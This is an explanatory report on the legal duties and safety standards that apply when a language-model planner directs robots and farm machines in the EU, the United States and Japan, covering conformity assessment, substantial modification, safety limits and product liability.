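Amazu and colleagues point out that process plants already record manual interventions but rarely analyse them. A site could check each month how often supervisors approved a request within a few seconds, which machines sent the most requests for help, and how long each machine waited for a response. This review should cover refusals, holds and false alarms as well as accidents. If supervisors refuse the same command every week, engineers can fix the skill or add a rule before someone approves the command by mistake.

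## Safety standards and legal duties

An incident log is good practice on any site that uses a planner, and EU law will soon make part of it compulsory. From 20 January 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require new machinery in the EU to be able to log which versions of its safety software have been loaded, for five years after each upload.

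| Date | EU rules for machines that a planner directs |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies, and companies must support their staff's AI literacy |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for extra AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Machines that reached the market under the old Directive before the changeover may remain on sale.

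### What the standards ask for

The Regulation sets goals, such as preventing errors in control logic from causing danger, and leaves most technical detail to voluntary standards. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), a manufacturer who follows a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only if the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. A manufacturer who uses another method has to show that the machine meets the requirements. Until harmonised standards for the new Regulation are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of the art.

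| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | The industrial robot itself |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | The complete robot cell, with its tools, workpieces and guards |
| ISO 18497:2024 | Automated farm machines |
| ISO 25119 | Safety-related control systems on tractors and farm machines |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related control systems on machinery in general |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry |

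The two parts of ISO 10218 divide the safety work between the robot's manufacturer and the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working cell. The manufacturer supplies safety functions such as speed monitoring and documents how reliable they are. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole application, because an arm that is harmless on its own can be dangerous when it holds a sharp part.

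Under ISO 13849, a designer rates each risk by how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. The rating sets the performance level, from a to e, that the safety function needs. The designer must then show that the sensor, logic and brake together reach that level, using evidence on failure rates, redundancy, self-tests and software development. IEC 61508 has four levels and covers a system's whole life. It requires engineers to analyse the impact of any change and repeat every stage of the safety work that the change affects. For all but the lowest level, the software part of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

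ISO 25119 applies similar reasoning to farm machines. Its rating depends partly on whether someone could regain control of the machine after a fault, so a driverless tractor may need a more reliable safety function than the same tractor with a driver. ISO 18497 covers obstacle protection, the zones in which a machine may work alone, and methods for testing both. The 2018 edition contained general principles but no specific benchmarks, which made it hard for regulators to use as a pass-or-fail test. The 2024 edition has four parts.

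A planner does not need a performance level as long as no safety function depends on it. This is a strong practical reason to keep planners separate from safety functions.

### Autonomous machines and their supervisors

The Machinery Regulation excludes type-approved tractors, which have their own EU law, but includes machinery mounted on them. According to its recitals, it covers vehicles without type approval, so a small orchard robot on sale in the EU would normally fall under it. It also excludes machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which may exempt some of the demonstration lines described earlier.

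The European Parliament and Council define autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm-machinery industry, it must also use physical borders or obstacle detection to stay safe within a defined area.

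The requirement that a machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive could cause trouble for orchard robots. Read strictly, it means a robot has to stop whenever it loses its radio link, which would rule out the long missions without a connection that the orchard planner was designed for. But supervision is defined as "non permanent", so on a looser reading the function could stay active while messages wait for a signal. A manufacturer might also argue that supervision isn't relevant for a small, slow robot in a fenced orchard.

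It is also unclear whether a remote planner counts as a supervisor or as part of the control system. If its missions counted as orders through the supervisory function, it could start and stop a robot but could not tell it to plant a row. The more natural reading is that a supervisor is a person and the planner is part of the control system. The rule on control logic would then require that planner errors not lead to a hazardous situation. No language model can guarantee this, so the boundary monitor and the brakes must keep planner errors from becoming hazardous.

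### Self-evolving safety functions

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines. The Regulation makes an exception for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for the task, must assess these. The exception covers components sold separately and systems built into a machine. When the system is built in, the notified body assesses only the self-evolving system.

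"Self-evolving" could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could cover any safety function whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if nobody changes the model afterwards. The narrower reading fits the word "evolving" better, and the rules on risk assessment support it by referring to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. The broader reading fits the concern behind the rule, since a trained network is hard to check even if it never changes. Most language models in planners do not learn during use, so the choice of reading matters a good deal for any planner that affects a safety function.

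Industry associations warned in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that people might interpret some of the new requirements in different ways. According to the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed the delay, they asked for at least 24 months between the completion of official guidance and the start of independent assessment. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups also asked to postpone requirements on software corruption and logging, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. The July 2026 amendment to the Machinery Regulation contains neither postponement. Baker McKenzie (2025) expected the Commission's guidance during 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

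### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply its rules for high-risk systems to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect three days later.

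The amendment moves machinery to a part of the Act, Section B of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Type-approved tractors were already there. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. In principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organisation that works on occupational risks. (The Act's other new date, 2 December 2027, is for uses such as recruitment.)

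These requirements will apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system in machinery is high-risk if the law requires an independent assessment and the system is either a safety component or the machine itself. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether a system is high-risk.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance, which seems to exempt most planners. But a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its supplier calls it. A planner in a fenced cell with working interlocks would probably be exempt, while one that directs a heavy sprayer across open land might not be.

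The text doesn't specify whether to judge the planner's failure with the machine's other safeguards in place. If those safeguards count, a reliable boundary monitor could take the sprayer's planner out of the high-risk class. If they don't, the planner could remain a safety component however good the monitor is. Counting them matches how engineers assess machines and gives companies a reason to add independent protection.

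Even if a planner is not classed as high-risk, the Act requires companies to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with it. Under the amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### Duties in the United States and Japan

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal law puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Federal rules also require factories to guard dangerous machine parts and to isolate machines from their energy supply during maintenance. No federal workplace standard deals specifically with robots, but inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can use a voluntary standard such as ISO 10218 as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. Farms have a separate, shorter set of rules,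 and Congress generally bars OSHA from spending money to enforce them on farms with ten or fewer employees.

California has required an operator at the controls of a moving tractor since about 1960, according to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. The current rule, section 3441(b), dates from 1977 and covers "all self-propelled equipment" moving under its own power. Cal/OSHA found no equivalent in the federal regulations.

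In December 2021, Monarch Tractor asked the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which adopts California's workplace safety rules, for an exception for tractors that can run without a driver. *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied* (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022) reports that the board voted 4–3 to refuse, and that Cal/OSHA had too little data to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Monarch kept a temporary permit to run driverless tractors and gather data.

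A later memo from the agency allows driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. The rule itself contains no such exception, so growers who rely on the memo depend on the agency not changing its interpretation. In November 2024 the board called for a study of possible reforms, and Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed the study in May 2026. The 1977 rule therefore appears to remain in force. Tim Bucher, who runs the farm-automation company Agtonomy, says in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* that his company operates freely in every state except California.

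Article 150-4 of Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires factory employers to put up a fence or take similar measures if contact with a working industrial robot could endanger workers. Since 2013, the labour ministry has accepted a robot without a fence if a risk assessment finds no such danger or if the robot and its installation meet the voluntary standard ISO 10218.

### A planner that only orders certified skills

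Suppose a factory in the EU has a production line that passed its conformity assessment, and in 2027 an integrator adds a planner that can call 20 of its existing skills in any order. The planner cannot change the guards, speed limits or protective stops. (EU law certifies machines and safety components. A "certified skill" here means an operation that the line's assessment covered.)

Someone has to revisit the risk assessment, because the original may have assumed a fixed sequence of skills. Two safe skills can be dangerous together, for example if an arm reaches over a conveyor just as the belt starts. With 20 skills there are 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three, too many to review one by one. It is easier to show that the guards and stops protect people whichever skills the planner calls, and to add an interlock for any dangerous combination. If the planner was part of the original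 design, this work belongs in the manufacturer's first assessment, which has to cover interactions between machines that work as a whole.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. Under the European Parliament and Council's rules, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

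If the existing protection is still sufficient, adding the planner is not a substantial modification, and the original manufacturer keeps its role. The factory, as the employer, still has to assess the risk to its workers. If the review shows that the line needs a new light curtain connected to the safety controller, the integrator becomes the manufacturer of the affected part and must carry out a new conformity assessment. If the factory's own engineers made the change, the factory takes on these duties instead. A farm business is in the same position, since only non-professional users are exempt. The threshold is lower for dealers and importers, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

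A protective measure that consists only of software is harder to classify. Suppose a contractor adds a planner to a robot that used to follow fixed routes, and the robot now needs a software boundary monitor that can apply its brakes. The contractor would probably become the manufacturer, because the Regulation covers modifications by "digital means" and includes software among safety components. On a narrower reading, only hardware is a protective device, so adding the monitor wouldn't count as adding one.

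Updating the language model should not require repeating the whole assessment. Under the recitals, manufacturers should consider foreseeable software updates from the start, so the original file can allow for a new model under stated conditions. The evidence would then be a record of the new version, proof that the safety settings have not changed, and test results showing that the controller still rejects forbidden calls. The site should also repeat its test missions, as after any other change to the planner.

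### A planner that can change a safety limit

If the planner can also raise the robot's speed limit or shrink its protective zone when the cell seems empty, the risk assessment has to cover those changes. A wrong value could remove the protection that made the planner's other mistakes harmless.

The Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. It also prohibits later changes by the machine or its operators if those changes could lead to a hazardous situation. On the strictest reading, a planner may never change these settings. A more flexible reading allows it to choose among settings that engineers have already shown to be safe, but not to set arbitrary values. For example, the safety controller might store two pairs of speed and zone size, each meeting the separation-distance formula. The planner requests a pair, and the controller shrinks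 the zone only after its own sensors confirm that the robot has slowed down. The planner has no more influence over safety than someone pressing a mode button.

Giving a planner such a power on an existing line will usually require changes to the safety control system and new protective devices, so whoever does this will probably become the manufacturer. A planner that decides what is safe is performing part of a safety function. A notified body must assess it if "self-evolving" is read broadly. If the term is read narrowly, the assessment route depends on how the company sells the planner. A planner sold separately might count as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions". Its manufacturer could then assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard is likely to exist soon for a language model. An integrator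 who builds the same planner into a cell might be able to assess it without a notified body, although the risk is the same.

The greatest difficulty is showing that a system is still safe after a model update. Performance level d requires a safety function to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without such a failure. That is 342 years of continuous running for one machine, or almost three and a half years for a hundred machines. A new model may behave differently, so the earlier hours would no longer count. If a notified body had approved the system, that body would also have to consider the change. A cloud model that its supplier can replace without notice is therefore unsuitable for a safety function.

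With the stored pairs, the safety evidence concerns the controller and its two settings. The language model can change every month without affecting it.

### When someone is hurt

Liability law determines who pays when a machine causes harm. The EU's new product liability rules, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and the supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the machine's manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. An injured technician might therefore have a claim against the integrator, the robot's maker or the supplier of the language model. The rules exclude damage to property used only for work, so a farm whose crop dies after a planner chooses the wrong weedkiller would have to rely on its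 contracts or on national law.

Those contracts also have to fill a gap in the AI Act. The Act requires suppliers of AI components for other high-risk products to agree in writing what information and technical help they will provide. That requirement does not apply to machinery after the move to Section B, and it isn't on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. Suppliers of general-purpose models still have to give some documentation to companies that build on those models, but it won't describe how the model behaves on a particular production line. An integrator should therefore negotiate notice of every model update and the right to keep the old version until testing is complete.
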